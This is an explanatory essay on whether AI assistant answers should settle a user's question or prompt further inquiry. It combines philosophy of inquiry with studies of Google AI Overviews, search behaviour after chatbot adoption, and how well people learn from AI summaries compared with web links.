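# Should an AI answer aim to close a user's inquiry or to extend it?

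## What it means to close or extend an inquiry

An answer from an AI assistant such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini can leave the user with nothing more to do, or it can lead them to ask again, look something up or try the next step alone. Developers influence which kind of answer users get by how they train and instruct the model, so they have to decide what an answer should aim to do.

An assistant that sees only the question "What is 5/6 minus 1/3?" can't tell whether a cook or a pupil is asking, and the two may need different answers. A cook whose recipe calls for 5/6 of a cup of milk, with 1/3 of a cup already in the bowl, needs only "1/2". For a pupil with a test the next day, that answer may be nearly useless, because the test will have different fractions. If the pupil habitually subtracts top from top and bottom from bottom, which gives 4/3 here, seeing the right number won't reveal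 what went wrong or show that 1/3 must first be converted to 2/6.

An answer closes an inquiry when the user stops asking because they have what they need, or believe they do. It extends an inquiry when it leads the user to ask, check, compare or work out something further. The definition of closing includes users who only believe they have what they need because a wrong answer can satisfy people as much as a right one.

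Premature closure means stopping at an answer that the evidence, or what one knows of the user's situation, does not yet support. In *The Zetetic*, a short survey of the philosophy of inquiry, Arianna Falbo retells the case of Claudia, who gets her nutrition news from a blog that promotes fashionable diets without scientific support. Claudia reads there that coconut oil in coffee is healthy, believes it and looks no further. Even if the claim is true, she stopped too soon. Some philosophers fault her for not gathering evidence. Others reply that her only fault is believing without grounds, and that she would be blameless if she had suspended judgment. An assistant can look for better evidence or state how weak the evidence is. Nobody doubts the arithmetic in the pupil's case, but a bare "1/2" is still premature if the pupil has told the assistant about tomorrow's test.

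Appropriate incompleteness means leaving part of an answer out, or open, because that serves the user's aim better. A tutor does this by suggesting that a student write 1/3 in sixths, then waiting. Incompleteness would be inappropriate if an assistant withheld the number from the cook to get another message.

### How a response can keep an inquiry going

A response can extend an inquiry in several ways, and they don't all serve the same person.

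| What the response contains | In the fraction example | Whom it serves |
|---|---|---|
| A clarifying question, which the model asks because it needs the reply in order to answer well | "Do you want the number or the method?" | Cook or pupil, if the reply changes the answer; otherwise it only costs time |
| A curiosity-oriented question, which invites the user to examine evidence, assumptions, causes or alternatives | "Could the result be bigger than 5/6?" | The pupil, who may notice that 4/3 is impossible |
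| A hint | "Try writing 1/3 in sixths." | The pupil, provided that the next step is within reach |
| A pointer to sources | A link to a lesson on common denominators | Anyone who needs to check the answer or learn more than it contains |
| Stated uncertainty | None needed, since the sum has one certain answer | Anyone about to act on a doubtful answer |
| A closing offer, which is a line at the end proposing more output | "Would you like me to write ten practice problems?" | The pupil, perhaps; also the company, if it measures success in messages |

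An offer of more help at the end of an answer is harder to classify. Ten practice problems might be what the pupil needs, and the cook will ignore them. But such offers also lengthen conversations, which a company may want for its own reasons. One can't tell from the wording alone whether an offer is there to help the user or to prolong the conversation.

### When may a person stop inquiring?

Philosophers disagree about when an inquiry should end. The best-known slogan for continuing comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who told an audience in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1898, "Do not block the way of inquiry." Pelkey (2018), in *Emptiness and desire in the first rule of logic*, points out that this is a corollary of Peirce's "first rule of logic", not the rule itself, as readers often assume. The rule is that to learn, one must desire to learn and must not be satisfied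 with what one already inclines to think. Pelkey argues that the dissatisfaction comes before the desire, or at least along with it. A person first senses that something is missing, then wants to know it, then makes an effort.

If that is right, an answer can block the way of inquiry just by satisfying the person who asked. Research on curiosity points in the same direction. In *Curiosity and Metacognition*, Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) review experiments in which people were least curious when they had no clue about an answer or felt overconfident about it, and in which they were more curious about trivia questions before learning the answers than after. They argue that the default ways people interact with chatbots put curiosity-driven learning at significant risk. Still, curiosity may fade after an answer because it has served its purpose. Peirce himself elsewhere described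 inquiry as a struggle that begins with doubt and ends when the doubt does, and he held that most of our beliefs are not open to real doubt. On that view, the cook, who has some doubts about the oven but none about fractions, doesn't block inquiry by moving on.

*Inquiry and Belief*, by the philosopher Jane Friedman (2019), is the main source for the view that a settled question should stay closed while it is settled. She first argues that inquiring takes more than doing the right actions. An actor preparing for a role could shadow a detective all day, knocking on the same doors, without inquiring into anything. The actor lacks the detective's attitude towards a question, such as wondering or being curious, which aims at getting the answer.

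The length of a conversation with an assistant doesn't show how long the user's inquiry lasts. A user may keep accepting the assistant's offers with no question in mind, or close the app and puzzle over the problem for a week. Users can also ask different questions in the same words. Friedman distinguishes complete answers, which fully settle a question, from partial ones, which only make progress on it. If a cook and a pupil both enter the same subtraction of fractions, "1/2" is a complete answer for the cook, who wants to know how much milk to add, but barely even a partial one for the pupil, who wants to know how to subtract fractions with different denominators.

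Friedman's norm is that one ought not inquire into a question while believing a complete answer to it. Her main evidence is a set of stories about Inspector Morse, the fictional Oxford detective, in which someone has shot a doctor. In the normal version, Morse investigates and eventually solves the crime. In another, Morse is the killer, and he interviews witnesses the next day to avoid suspicion. In a further version, an old enemy has planted false memories of the killing in his mind, so he sincerely believes he did it. It is very hard to describe either the guilty Morse or the deceived one as wondering who killed the doctor, since both are only pretending to investigate. People can believe an answer and still wonder about the question, as when they momentarily forget that they know where their keys are, but Friedman counts this as a kind of incoherence, like believing both a claim and its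 denial. She adds that it sounds dreadful to assert that Morse killed the doctor and then wonder aloud who did.

The deceived Morse's false belief closes the question for him as firmly as knowledge closes it for the guilty one. His case matters most here because a user who has accepted a wrong answer from an assistant is in the same position.

Friedman argues that a fully rational person who double-checks first drops the belief, or puts it on hold, and then reopens the question. Her norm also allows people to collect more evidence for other purposes, such as convincing a stubborn friend. She uses the norm to explain a common intuition about high stakes, such as that a doctor about to operate ought to check the details again. If one ought not both inquire and believe, and the doctor ought to inquire, then the doctor ought not yet to believe.

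Elise Woodard, in *Why Double-Check?*, thinks that this requires careful people to give up too much. She describes Riley, who solves an algebra problem in an exam and thereby knows that x = 15. With time left over, Riley puts 15 back into the original equation to confirm it. Woodard claims that Riley knows the answer the whole time and is still rational to check it. Otherwise, she argues, we would have to accept the odd result that a well-prepared pupil who finishes early lacks knowledge while she checks her work, but a classmate who knew the same answers keeps that knowledge simply because he ran out of time.

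What would anyone gain by checking what they know? Woodard lists six things:

- certainty
- knowing that one knows
- more confidence
- a belief that will hold up better against later evidence
- stronger justification
- protection against errors that the original method might have missed

Knowledge doesn't guarantee any of these, unless the standard for it is so high that people hardly ever meet it. Woodard's opponents could reply that in such cases Riley is inquiring into a different question, such as whether Riley knows that x = 15. Woodard answers that this confuses the reason for a check with its subject. She holds that Riley is checking whether x is 15, and that no other question plausibly fits. Haziza (2023), in *Inquiring and Making Sure*, takes a middle position, arguing that checking what one knows can be rational but still aims at knowledge, because the checker is making sure of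 having it.

Friedman and Woodard's disagreement matters little to someone designing an assistant, because it hardly affects what a response should contain. Both would let the pupil check the answer by putting it back into the problem. They differ over what should happen to the pupil's belief during the check.

Falbo's own position, in *Inquiry for the Mistaken and Confused*, changes more, because it widens the range of things a person might be after. Her example is Gertrude, who wonders why Bertrand Russell quit smoking, although he never did. Some philosophers hold that one should inquire into a question only if one knows that it has a true answer, which would make Gertrude's inquiry improper. Falbo replies that inquiring is often the best way for mistaken people to discover their mistakes. She proposes a looser norm, on which inquiry into a question is permissible only if it isn't rational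 to be sure that inquiring will bring no epistemic improvement on it. Improvement can mean learning the answer, understanding it more deeply, becoming certain, clearing up a confusion or giving up a false belief. Assistants often meet people like Gertrude. No direct answer to her question is true, so a good response corrects the question, because simply supplying a reason would close the inquiry on a falsehood.

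Falbo's norm is, as she says, fairly weak. It allows the cook to go on and study common denominators but gives the cook no reason to. Woodard argues that people who know something may sometimes be required to double-check it, but neither she nor Falbo suggests that every answered question calls for more work. Their case against Friedman is therefore not a case for assistants that always prolong the conversation.

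Too much interesting material can also hinder an inquiry. In *The Zetetic*, Falbo adapts Friedman's case of Flavio, a waiter who has to count the guests at a wedding so that the kitchen can send out enough tiramisu. He keeps noticing other things, such as the DJ's song, an unfinished plate of eggplant and a man with an enormous moustache. He has good evidence for each belief he forms, but together these distractions keep him from finishing the count. Friedman's principle is that anyone who wants to figure out the answer to a question ought to take the means necessary to do so, and at some point that requires ignoring everything else. A true, well-sourced suggestion at the end of an AI's response can likewise distract a user from the question they are trying to answer.

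Apart from saving time, closing one question often lets a person move on to the next. Brian Weatherson (2024), in the chapter *Inquiry*, disagrees with Friedman about where belief belongs in inquiry. He holds that treating something as settled means above all being willing to start a new inquiry from it. The cook who accepts "1/2" can go on to ask whether the batter is too thin.

### Handing mental work to a tool

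Psychologists have studied a similar trade-off in cognitive offloading, which means using something outside one's head to do mental work. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016), a review, covers written reminders, navigation devices, and even tilting one's head to read a rotated page. Offloading lets people do more than they could unaided, but they may remember less of what they hand over, or get less practice at it, and notice only when the tool is gone. People also decide when to offload partly by judging their own abilities, and they can judge badly.

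The benefit can extend to learning. In *Saving-Enhanced Memory*, Storm and Stone (2015) had people study one computer file and then another. People who had saved the first file before opening the second remembered more of the second. The advantage disappeared when saving seemed unreliable, or when the first file held too little to interfere with remembering the second. The experiments tested memory, not reasoning, so they are limited evidence about learning fractions. The finding does fit the cook, who puts one thing safely aside to attend to another, but it fits the pupil badly, because the pupil will be tested on what was put aside.

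Pocket calculators are a precedent, since some teachers in the 1970s feared that children would lose the ability to do arithmetic. *The calculator analogy* (Voinea, Porsdam Mann et al., 2026) reports that four meta-analyses found small to moderate effects on mathematical learning, mostly positive, and no general erosion of skills. Pupils who practised with calculators but took tests without them showed little gain and no loss. Gains were largest when teachers had designed the lessons around the calculator.

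Voinea and colleagues doubt that the reassurance drawn from calculators applies to language models. They divide a task into input, transformation and output. When friends split a bill, a calculator does the adding and dividing, but they still have to decide which numbers to add, why to divide and what the result means. A language model can do all of this. The difference between the two tools is small when a pupil enters only "5/6 minus 1/3", because the pupil has already worked out that the problem calls for subtraction. It becomes large when the pupil pastes in a whole word problem and gets back a finished solution with the reasoning included.

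### How much assistant use is inquiry?

Many requests to an assistant involve no inquiry in Friedman's sense. Someone who wants an email shortened, for example, isn't wondering about anything. In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) sorted a large sample of messages from consumer accounts by what the user seemed to want. In about 49 percent, classed as "asking", the user sought information or advice. In another 40 percent, classed as "doing", the user wanted a piece of work such as a draft or code. The remaining 11 percent, classed as "expressing", fit neither category. Users asked for tutoring or teaching in around a tenth of all messages.

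Roughly half of this use could count as inquiry, though some asking may not be inquiry and some doing may be. The cook and the pupil would both count as asking, although only the pupil has something to learn. A pupil who pastes in homework and tells the AI to solve it would probably count as doing, but a teacher might say that this pupil needs an open question more than anyone. The figures describe messages, and two people can send the same message for different reasons.

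### The argument for each aim

An assistant that aims to close an inquiry takes users at their word. Someone who asks for a number usually wants the number, for a purpose the assistant can't see, and each added question or suggestion takes time to read and may distract from that purpose. A user who also wants the method can easily ask "how did you get that?" afterward. If the assistant withholds the number by default, everyone who only needed the number has to ask twice. Adults may also reasonably resent being treated as pupils when they haven't asked for a lesson.

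The argument for extending an inquiry is that people often can't tell when they need to continue. Gertrude doesn't know that her question rests on a mistake, and the pupil who subtracts bottom from bottom doesn't know that this is a bad habit. Being free to ask a follow-up question doesn't much help someone who sees no reason to ask one. Voinea and colleagues think that language models make such reasons harder to see, because their text looks finished even when it is wrong. The polished answer then encourages the person who would have to check it to stop. Voinea and colleagues want schools to teach patience and intellectual humility in using these systems, but they also want developers to build reflective questions and prompts into the assistants, so that pupils see them without having to know that they need them.

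## Google's AI summaries and where a search ends

Long before Google wrote answers, its engineers had to work out whether a search had succeeded. Users rarely tell a search engine that they are done, so engineers looked at what people clicked. They used clicks to rank results and to compare versions of a search engine. When someone clicked on nothing and didn't try another query, engineers usually took it as a sign that the search had failed.

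Li, Huffman and Tokuda (2009) argued in *Good Abandonment in Mobile and PC Internet Search* that when a user neither opens a result nor changes the query, the results page itself has often met their need. The researchers called this good abandonment. For example, someone who types "1 USD in GBP" and sees the exchange rate on the results page has no reason to click.

To estimate how common it was, the three Google researchers sampled abandoned searches from the company's 2008 logs for the United States, Japan and China. They counted a search as abandoned if the user clicked nothing and made no further query in the next 24 hours. They judged by hand whether an ideal results page could have met the likely need behind each search. In the United States, they answered yes or maybe for 54.8 percent of abandoned searches on phones and 31.8 percent on PCs. The lowest figure was 19 percent, for PCs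 in Japan.

These figures are upper limits, because Google's actual results pages didn't always show the answers they could have. For example, a results page could have given the taxi fare from LaGuardia airport to New York, but Google's didn't. Of the searches that a results page could have answered, Google's pages clearly or possibly answered an average of 56 percent on PCs and 70 percent on phones. Even these percentages are guesses, because Li and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't tell from the logs what users really needed or whether they got it.

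They also judged that the results page could never satisfy some searches. One was "how to ace an amazon phone interview", because useful advice would not fit in the short excerpt under a link. A language model can now write that advice at the top of the page. People can therefore leave without clicking after asking much harder questions than the price of a dollar, and it is easier to stop too soon on harder questions.

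Search companies had been adding direct answers for years before that. Lydia Chilton and Jaime Teevan studied the practice in 2011, in *Addressing people's information needs directly in a web search result page*. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, cite their paper among studies which found that such features can draw attention, affect how users judge credibility and reduce clicks. By 2016, a missing click could mean either a failed search or a satisfied user, as Khabsa, Crook and colleagues (2016) explain in *Learning to Account for Good Abandonment in Search Success Metrics*. Williams, Kiselava and colleagues (2016), in *Detecting Good Abandonment in Mobile Search*, pointed out that satisfied users who never click are a problem for any measure based on clicks and time spent on pages.

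Marketers and publishers now talk more about zero-click searches, in which the user opens none of the results. The term covers more than abandonment, since someone who tries three queries and clicks on a result only after the third has made two zero-click searches but abandoned nothing. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis by the research firm SparkToro, which found that as many as 68 percent of US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click through to a public website.

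### What people did after seeing a summary

In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, which are summaries that a language model writes from web pages. They usually appear at the top of the search results and link to some of their sources. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) quotes Google's stated policy, which is to show a summary when Google expects it to help people more than the ordinary results would and is confident that it is good.

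Chapekis and colleagues at the Pew Research Center recorded the web browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. Participants made 68,879 distinct Google searches, about 18 percent of which produced an AI Overview. Longer queries and queries that began with a question word were more likely to produce one. People clicked on a search result in 8 percent of visits to results pages with an overview and 15 percent of visits to pages without one. When there was an overview, they clicked on a source cited in it in only 1 percent of visits. They ended their browsing session on 26 percent of pages with an overview and 16 percent of pages without one.

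Google chooses which queries get a summary, so part of this gap could come from the queries themselves. Someone who looks up a celebrity's age may leave quickly whatever is on the page. The researchers therefore fitted a statistical model that adjusts for a query's wording and length and for differences in how often people click. Raising the constant *e* to the power of each coefficient gives an odds ratio, which is the odds with a summary divided by the odds without one. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference.

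| Type of query | Odds ratio for clicking a result | Odds ratio for ending the session |
|---|---|---|
| Not phrased as a question | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| Phrased as a question | 0.57 | 1.18 |

The ratios are for queries that don't contain both a noun and a verb. For queries that do, the ratios for ending the session are higher, at 1.79 and 1.31, but the pattern is the same. An overview roughly halves the odds of a click for both kinds of query, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. But the link between an overview and ending the session is much weaker when people ask a question.

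This is because people who ask questions often stop even without an overview. For a typical panelist, the coefficients imply that the chance of ending the session rises from about 14 to 21 percent with an overview if the query isn't a question, but only from about 19 to 21 percent if it is. Perhaps Google's older direct answers had already met many of those needs, or perhaps someone with a single question tends to have nothing else to look up. The extra stopping is smaller for questions, the queries that most clearly call for an answer, which counts somewhat against the view that people stop because the overview has answered them.

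The study is observational, as Chapekis and colleagues stress, so it can't establish that overviews caused the differences. The researchers also didn't see the pages their panelists saw. They collected the results pages on April 10 and 11, up to six weeks after the searches, and Google may have added or dropped summaries by then. If such errors were random, they would have made the differences look smaller than they were. A session also counted as ended once the person had left the browser for five seconds, even if they had only checked a text message before going back to comparing recipes.

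### An experiment that hid the summaries

Measuring the effect of the summaries themselves requires removing them for some people at random. Agarwal and Sen (2026) did this with a Chrome extension in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google and Chrome on a desktop computer, and followed each for up to two weeks in January and February 2026. They had planned to recruit about 1,500, according to their preregistration, *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), but had calculated that 125 people per group would be enough to detect a change of five percentage points in clicks.

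The extension left Google as it was for 396 people. For another 374, it removed every AI Overview before they could see it and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-like search page, whenever they searched. More than 95 percent of people in the first two groups noticed no change or weren't sure, so they probably weren't trying to please the researchers.

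Agarwal and Sen released a first draft in April and a revision in June. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026) gives the revised headline figures, and PPC Land, a news site for search marketers, reported the details behind them. "Organic" clicks are clicks on results that aren't ads.

| | April draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| Searches by the first two groups | 70,132 | 68,089 |
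| Share of searches that called up an overview | 42% | 41% |
| Organic clicks per such search, overview shown / hidden | 0.38 / 0.61 | 0.37 / 0.62 |
| Zero-click searches, overview shown / hidden | 72% / 54% | 73% / 54% |
| Effect of overviews on organic clicks | down 38% | down 39.8% |
| Effect of overviews on zero-click searches | up 33% | up 34.5% |

The main results barely changed between drafts. For searches that wouldn't have called up an overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, as expected if the extension did only what it was meant to do. In the revision, Agarwal and Sen also separated searches by purpose. Overviews clearly reduced clicks when people were looking for information. The researchers couldn't detect an effect when people were trying to reach a particular site or buy something, but they had fewer of those searches to study.

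The effect also depended on the summary's position. More than 87 percent of summaries were at the very top of the page, and clicks rose by 88 percent when those were hidden. Hiding a summary lower down made no measurable difference to clicks. Google doesn't place summaries at random, so differences between the queries may explain some of this gap.

People didn't search noticeably more or less often when the extension hid the summaries. Participants in the control group made about 98 searches each over the two weeks, and in the April draft those in the other group made about five fewer, though the data are compatible with anything from 22 fewer to 12 more. At the end, both groups rated their satisfaction with Google, the quality of its information and the ease of finding things at about 4 out of 5 on average, with no detectable difference between the groups.

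People in AI Mode were much less satisfied than the control group, rating their satisfaction 1.14 points lower and ease 0.87 points lower. They made 0.36 external clicks per search, compared with 0.53 in the control group. Many removed the extension or found a way around it. The average participant may have liked AI Mode even less than these scores suggest, because the people who disliked it most were probably the most likely to leave. Their leaving also means the comparison is no longer a clean experiment, and Agarwal and Sen treat it as exploratory.

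A second randomised experiment, by Stephanie Wang and colleagues, supports the same conclusion. It studied 1,100 people using Google in their everyday browsing, according to *Examining New Research* (Lazuk, 2026), a marketer's commentary on the paper. Lazuk reports that removing AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches that led to a click by 8.8 percentage points, while giving people only AI Mode lowered it by 18.8 points and reduced their trust and satisfaction. Some of them complained that they had trouble reaching specific websites. Low ratings for AI Mode therefore don't necessarily mean that its answers were bad, because someone who types the name of their bank wants the bank's site, and even a good written answer gets in the way.

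### Finished sooner or cut short?

Of every 100 searches with an AI Overview in the revised experiment, 73 ended without a click. About 54 would have ended that way even if the extension had hidden the overview. The other 19 or so ended without a click because of the summary, assuming that summaries never prompt a click that wouldn't have happened otherwise. These figures don't show whether those users had what they needed or stopped too soon.

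*AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen), a summary from Agarwal's institution, favours the first reading. It describes users as content with the answers on Google's page and as seeing no need to visit the original source. In *No Cure Without Evidence?*, Radsch (2026) reads the same experiment as proof that Google takes visitors from publishers and gives users nothing in return.

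Users didn't rate search as easier with the summaries, though one might expect them to if the summaries had simply met their needs sooner. The lost visits also don't appear to have been the least useful ones, such as those where someone opens a page, gets a date and leaves. If they had been, the visits people made when the summaries were hidden would have been shorter on average. Agarwal and Sen found no meaningful difference between the groups in how long people stayed, how often they left within ten seconds, or how often they used the back button.

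But neither finding rules out that the summaries saved time. People may stay on a page for two minutes because the article is good, or because the one fact they want is below a long introduction. The survey asked people to rate two weeks of searching overall, and well over half of their searches wouldn't have produced an overview in either group. Saving twenty seconds on some of the others might not raise anyone's rating from a 4 to a 5. Most participants didn't notice that the summaries were missing, so they would hardly have noticed a small time saving.

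The survey is even worse at detecting premature closure. For users who believe a wrong summary, the question is closed, as it is for Friedman's deceived Morse, so they have no reason to give Google a low score. Equal ratings could therefore hide a benefit, a harm or some of each. A company that trained its models on such ratings would have the same trouble detecting these effects.

Hiding the summaries added 0.15 clicks per search among people less comfortable with AI tools and about 0.28 among those more comfortable, according to the April draft. Agarwal and Sen suggest that the second group is better at getting value out of the summaries. It's just as possible that these people are quicker to accept what a summary tells them, so the difference between the groups doesn't settle the matter either.

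A count of clicks can't distinguish these possibilities. If a cook searches for the number of tablespoons in a third of a cup, and Claudia, who believed a diet blog about coconut oil in coffee, searches for whether the oil is healthy, each makes one zero-click search if they read a summary and leave. The cook is done, but Claudia may have stopped too soon, depending on what the summary told her and how good its evidence was. If she had clicked, she might have landed on the diet blog, and her visit would have counted as engagement.

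Counts of searches without a click depend heavily on the method. Agarwal and Sen found that about 60 percent of all searches in their control group were zero-click. In the Pew study, people clicked on none of the ordinary results in at least 85 percent of visits, partly because the researchers could match clicks only to links on pages they had collected later. Searches with and without a summary can be compared within each study, but the difference between the studies is not evidence of a change in how people search.

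To choose between the two readings, researchers would need to know what each person wanted to find out, what they believed when they stopped and whether that belief was right. Researchers would also want to know how long the search took and, for someone like the pupil, how much they learned. Browsing records contain little of this information.

### Google's replies

Google dismissed the Pew study as the product of "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset", as PPC Land reported. The objection has some force against an observational study, but less against the experiment, in which people made their own searches and were randomly assigned to see the summaries or not. The two studies also found similar drops in clicks on results. Clicks were 47 percent lower in the Pew data when a summary was present, and summaries reduced them by about 40 percent in the experiment.

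Liz Reid, Google's head of search, has also argued that the total number of clicks from Google is "relatively stable" and that clicks from pages with AI Overviews are of higher quality. The first claim could be true even if each summary reduces visits to websites, if people also search more. But the experiment found no detectable increase in searches within two weeks. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the experiment's measures of visits, though Agarwal and Sen caution that time spent on a page is difficult to record accurately.

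In December 2026 Google reported that half of the sites that appear daily in its AI features in Search get a higher click-through rate there than in Search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, checked the websites he had access to and found that most of them didn't. He adds that his sites aren't a fair sample, so Google may still be right. But a click-through rate is the share of appearances that led to a click. It doesn't measure how many people would have visited if there had been no summary. Estimating that requires a comparison like Agarwal and Sen's.

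Summaries can sometimes send people on to other sites. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) found that AI Overviews reduced traffic to Wikipedia, which they contrast with a positive effect on activity at the discussion site Reddit. They suggest that Reddit may have gained because overviews often cite it, even though it doesn't usually rank near the top of the ordinary results. In Agarwal and Sen's data, links inside the overviews accounted for only about 8 percent of all clicks, and they propose that Google make those links much more prominent. In June 2026, Britain's competition regulator ordered Google to credit publishers with clear links and to let them keep their content out of its AI search features.

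A more visible link barely inconveniences users. The cook can ignore it, and Claudia would at least see where the claim about coconut oil came from.

### Searching after adopting a chatbot

A chatbot can replace a search altogether. Nicolas Padilla and colleagues followed 2,041 Americans who began using ChatGPT or a rival chatbot in the year after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, and compared them with people who hadn't started yet. UCLA Anderson Review reports that the new users' use of ordinary search engines didn't detectably change for about 20 weeks, then fell by 21.7 percent relative to the average before they started. Searches with words such as "how" and "why" dropped sharply, but people kept using search engines to find particular websites.

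Padilla and colleagues attribute the delay to people gradually learning which questions a chatbot handled well, and only then ceasing to double-check its answers with a web search. If so, many users stopped checking while chatbots still often made up facts. Woodard's defence of checking even what one already knows would apply more strongly to these users, who often didn't know the answer. But the explanation remains a guess, because browsing records can't show why someone searched.

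Other researchers have found that search increases at first. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, studied 1,008 US households that started using ChatGPT regularly between late 2024 and mid-2025. In the first four weeks, these households made almost nine more conventional searches a week than expected from a comparison with later adopters, on top of an average of about 35. After 20 to 30 weeks they were making about 14 fewer, a fall of 39 percent. Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Search*, also found a short-lived rise and suggest that chatbots can complement search. The answers may have raised new questions at first, or people may have started using ChatGPT because a new project or job search already gave them more to look up.

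To get around this problem, Shi and colleagues studied a change that users didn't choose. On February 5, 2025, OpenAI opened ChatGPT's web search to people without an account. The researchers compared 945 households that already used ChatGPT without an account to 429 that used Google's Gemini. ChatGPT use rose, but the estimated average change in conventional searches was zero, give or take nearly four searches a week. This replaces the 9.4 percent drop estimated in an earlier version of the study, which PPC Land reported in a headline. Households that had searched little beforehand did cut back, by about 36 percent. Those that had searched a lot showed no clear change, possibly because they more often used search to reach videos and discussions, which an answer can't replace.

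People also open far fewer websites from ChatGPT than from Google. Shi and colleagues found that 5.4 percent of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1 percent of Google queries. They note that a session without a recorded visit might mean that the user got a satisfactory answer, abandoned the task or made a visit that they could not link to ChatGPT from their data. Many sessions also involve no inquiry.

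Fewer searches and visits don't necessarily mean less inquiry. The researchers couldn't see what people typed into ChatGPT, and they counted each conversation as one session unless the user came back to it after more than an hour. If someone who used to make three Google searches about a rash now asks ChatGPT ten questions about it in a row, the researchers would count three fewer searches and one more session.

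## Learning a topic from a chatbot summary or from web links

Asking people to explain a topic to someone else after they stop searching can show what they have learned, which browsing records can't. *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reported seven online and laboratory experiments of this kind, with 10,462 participants in all. In most of them, people used either a chatbot or web links to learn about a topic, such as how to grow a vegetable garden, and then wrote advice on it for a friend. They could usually search or prompt the chatbot for as long as they liked.

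People who learned from a chatbot's summary spent less time learning and felt they had learned less. They put less time and thought into the advice they wrote, and felt less ownership of it. Their advice was shorter, contained fewer facts and was more like what others in the same group wrote.

### The same facts in two forms

In the first experiment, 1,104 paid participants from the research website Prolific imagined that a friend wanted to plant a vegetable garden. One group researched how to do this with Google and the other with ChatGPT. The two groups probably read different things, so the ChatGPT users' advice might have been more generic only because what they read was less varied.

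*Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two further experiments that dealt with this problem. In one, 1,979 people each typed a single query about the garden, and the researchers showed them all the same results, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. In the other, everyone used Google to look for advice on living more healthily and saw either its ordinary results or its AI Overview. In both experiments, people who got a summary again wrote thinner advice. Differences in the facts can't explain the first result, and attitudes to ChatGPT as a product can't explain the second. Neither experiment rules out both explanations alone, so the argument needs the two together.

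In a fourth experiment, a separate group of readers rated the advice from the Google comparison without knowing how the writers had learned about the topic. Melumad (2025), in *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, reports that readers found the advice less informative and less helpful, and were less likely to adopt it, when the writers had learned from summaries.

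The readers' ratings matter because brevity and similarity are weak signs of shallow knowledge. Someone who understands gardening well may need only four sentences to explain it. Similarity is an even weaker sign, because people who read the same summary will give similar advice however well they understood it, whereas people with a list of links will open different pages. The ratings avoid most of these problems, although length alone may impress readers, and a reader who has never grown a tomato can't tell whether the advice is right.

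A reliable difference also needn't be large. If the 1,979 people were split evenly, that experiment had a good chance of detecting a difference of only about an eighth of a standard deviation, which nobody would notice when comparing two people's advice.

### Why a summary might teach less

Melumad and Yun think that people learn about a topic by finding and combining sources, and that a summary takes this work away. Suppose one page tells a new gardener to plant tomatoes outside in mid-April and another says late May. To reconcile them, the gardener has to work out that the date depends on the last frost, and can then apply the same rule to peppers. A summary might give only the right date for tomatoes. Other researchers had already described a similar problem. *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (Yang, Shin and colleagues, 2024), for example, describes a trade-off between efficiency and depth of processing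 when chatbots give instant answers.

In the experiments, summaries led people to put in less effort and produce thinner advice, even when the facts were the same. This could be because they did less work combining sources or because they spent less time on the material. Participants mostly decided for themselves when to stop, so the two differences occurred together, and people usually learn less in less time, whatever they do with the material. Researchers could separate the two explanations by keeping the time equal, or by giving people a summary and having them do some of the combining anyway.

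The experiment with identical results narrows the explanation a little. Everyone in it typed just one query, so the web group can't have learned more by refining a search. The remaining differences were in opening pages, reading them and putting their contents together.

The evidence about knowledge is indirect too. According to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy*, the researchers judged the depth of participants' knowledge from their own reports, human judges' evaluations and text-analysis software. *NMSU researcher co-leads national study showing AI prompts passive learning* (2025), a press release from Yun's university, New Mexico State, states that people who used summaries "retained less". But participants wrote their advice right after their research, so it doesn't show what they would remember a week later. They may also have known things about soil that they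 didn't write down.

People who got summaries rated their own learning lower than people who got web links did, yet they stopped sooner, even though most were free to go on. Each person used only one tool, so they may not have known that others were learning more. But they seem more likely to have stopped because they thought they had enough for the task than because the summary made them overestimate how much they had learned.

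### Low stakes, saved time and older models

Participants were paid to advise an imaginary friend, and their pay didn't depend on the quality of the advice. Hedrih points out that people with a personal stake in what they learn might behave differently. Someone who has already bought seeds, for example, might ask ChatGPT more questions. The researchers respond that later experiments gave the same results with topics that were highly relevant to the participants. This partly addresses the objection, but a person can care about a topic and still have nothing to lose by writing a poor paragraph about it.

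Another objection is that the experiments treat saved time as a lack of effort. A gardener who wants to plant tomatoes before dark benefits from a shorter search, and the quality of the advice they could later write for a friend hardly matters. Melumad and Yun don't deny this. Melumad recommends AI for quick factual answers and says that summaries alone are less helpful to people who want deep knowledge they can apply elsewhere.

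Newer models have also replaced the chatbots these participants used. Melumad and Yun attribute the effect to the way language models inherently summarize many sources instead of linking to each. If that is right, a more accurate model would give the gardener better facts but no more practice at reconciling them. A clearer summary might even lead people to stop sooner. This is a prediction, and studies from 2026 have had mixed results.

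### Other comparisons of chatbots and search

An earlier experiment, by Stadler and colleagues in 2024, had a similar result. According to *Cognitive Ease at a cost*, a summary from the Technical University of Munich, 91 college students used either ChatGPT-3.5 or Google to reach and justify recommendations. Students who used ChatGPT found the work less demanding but gave weaker reasons for their conclusions.

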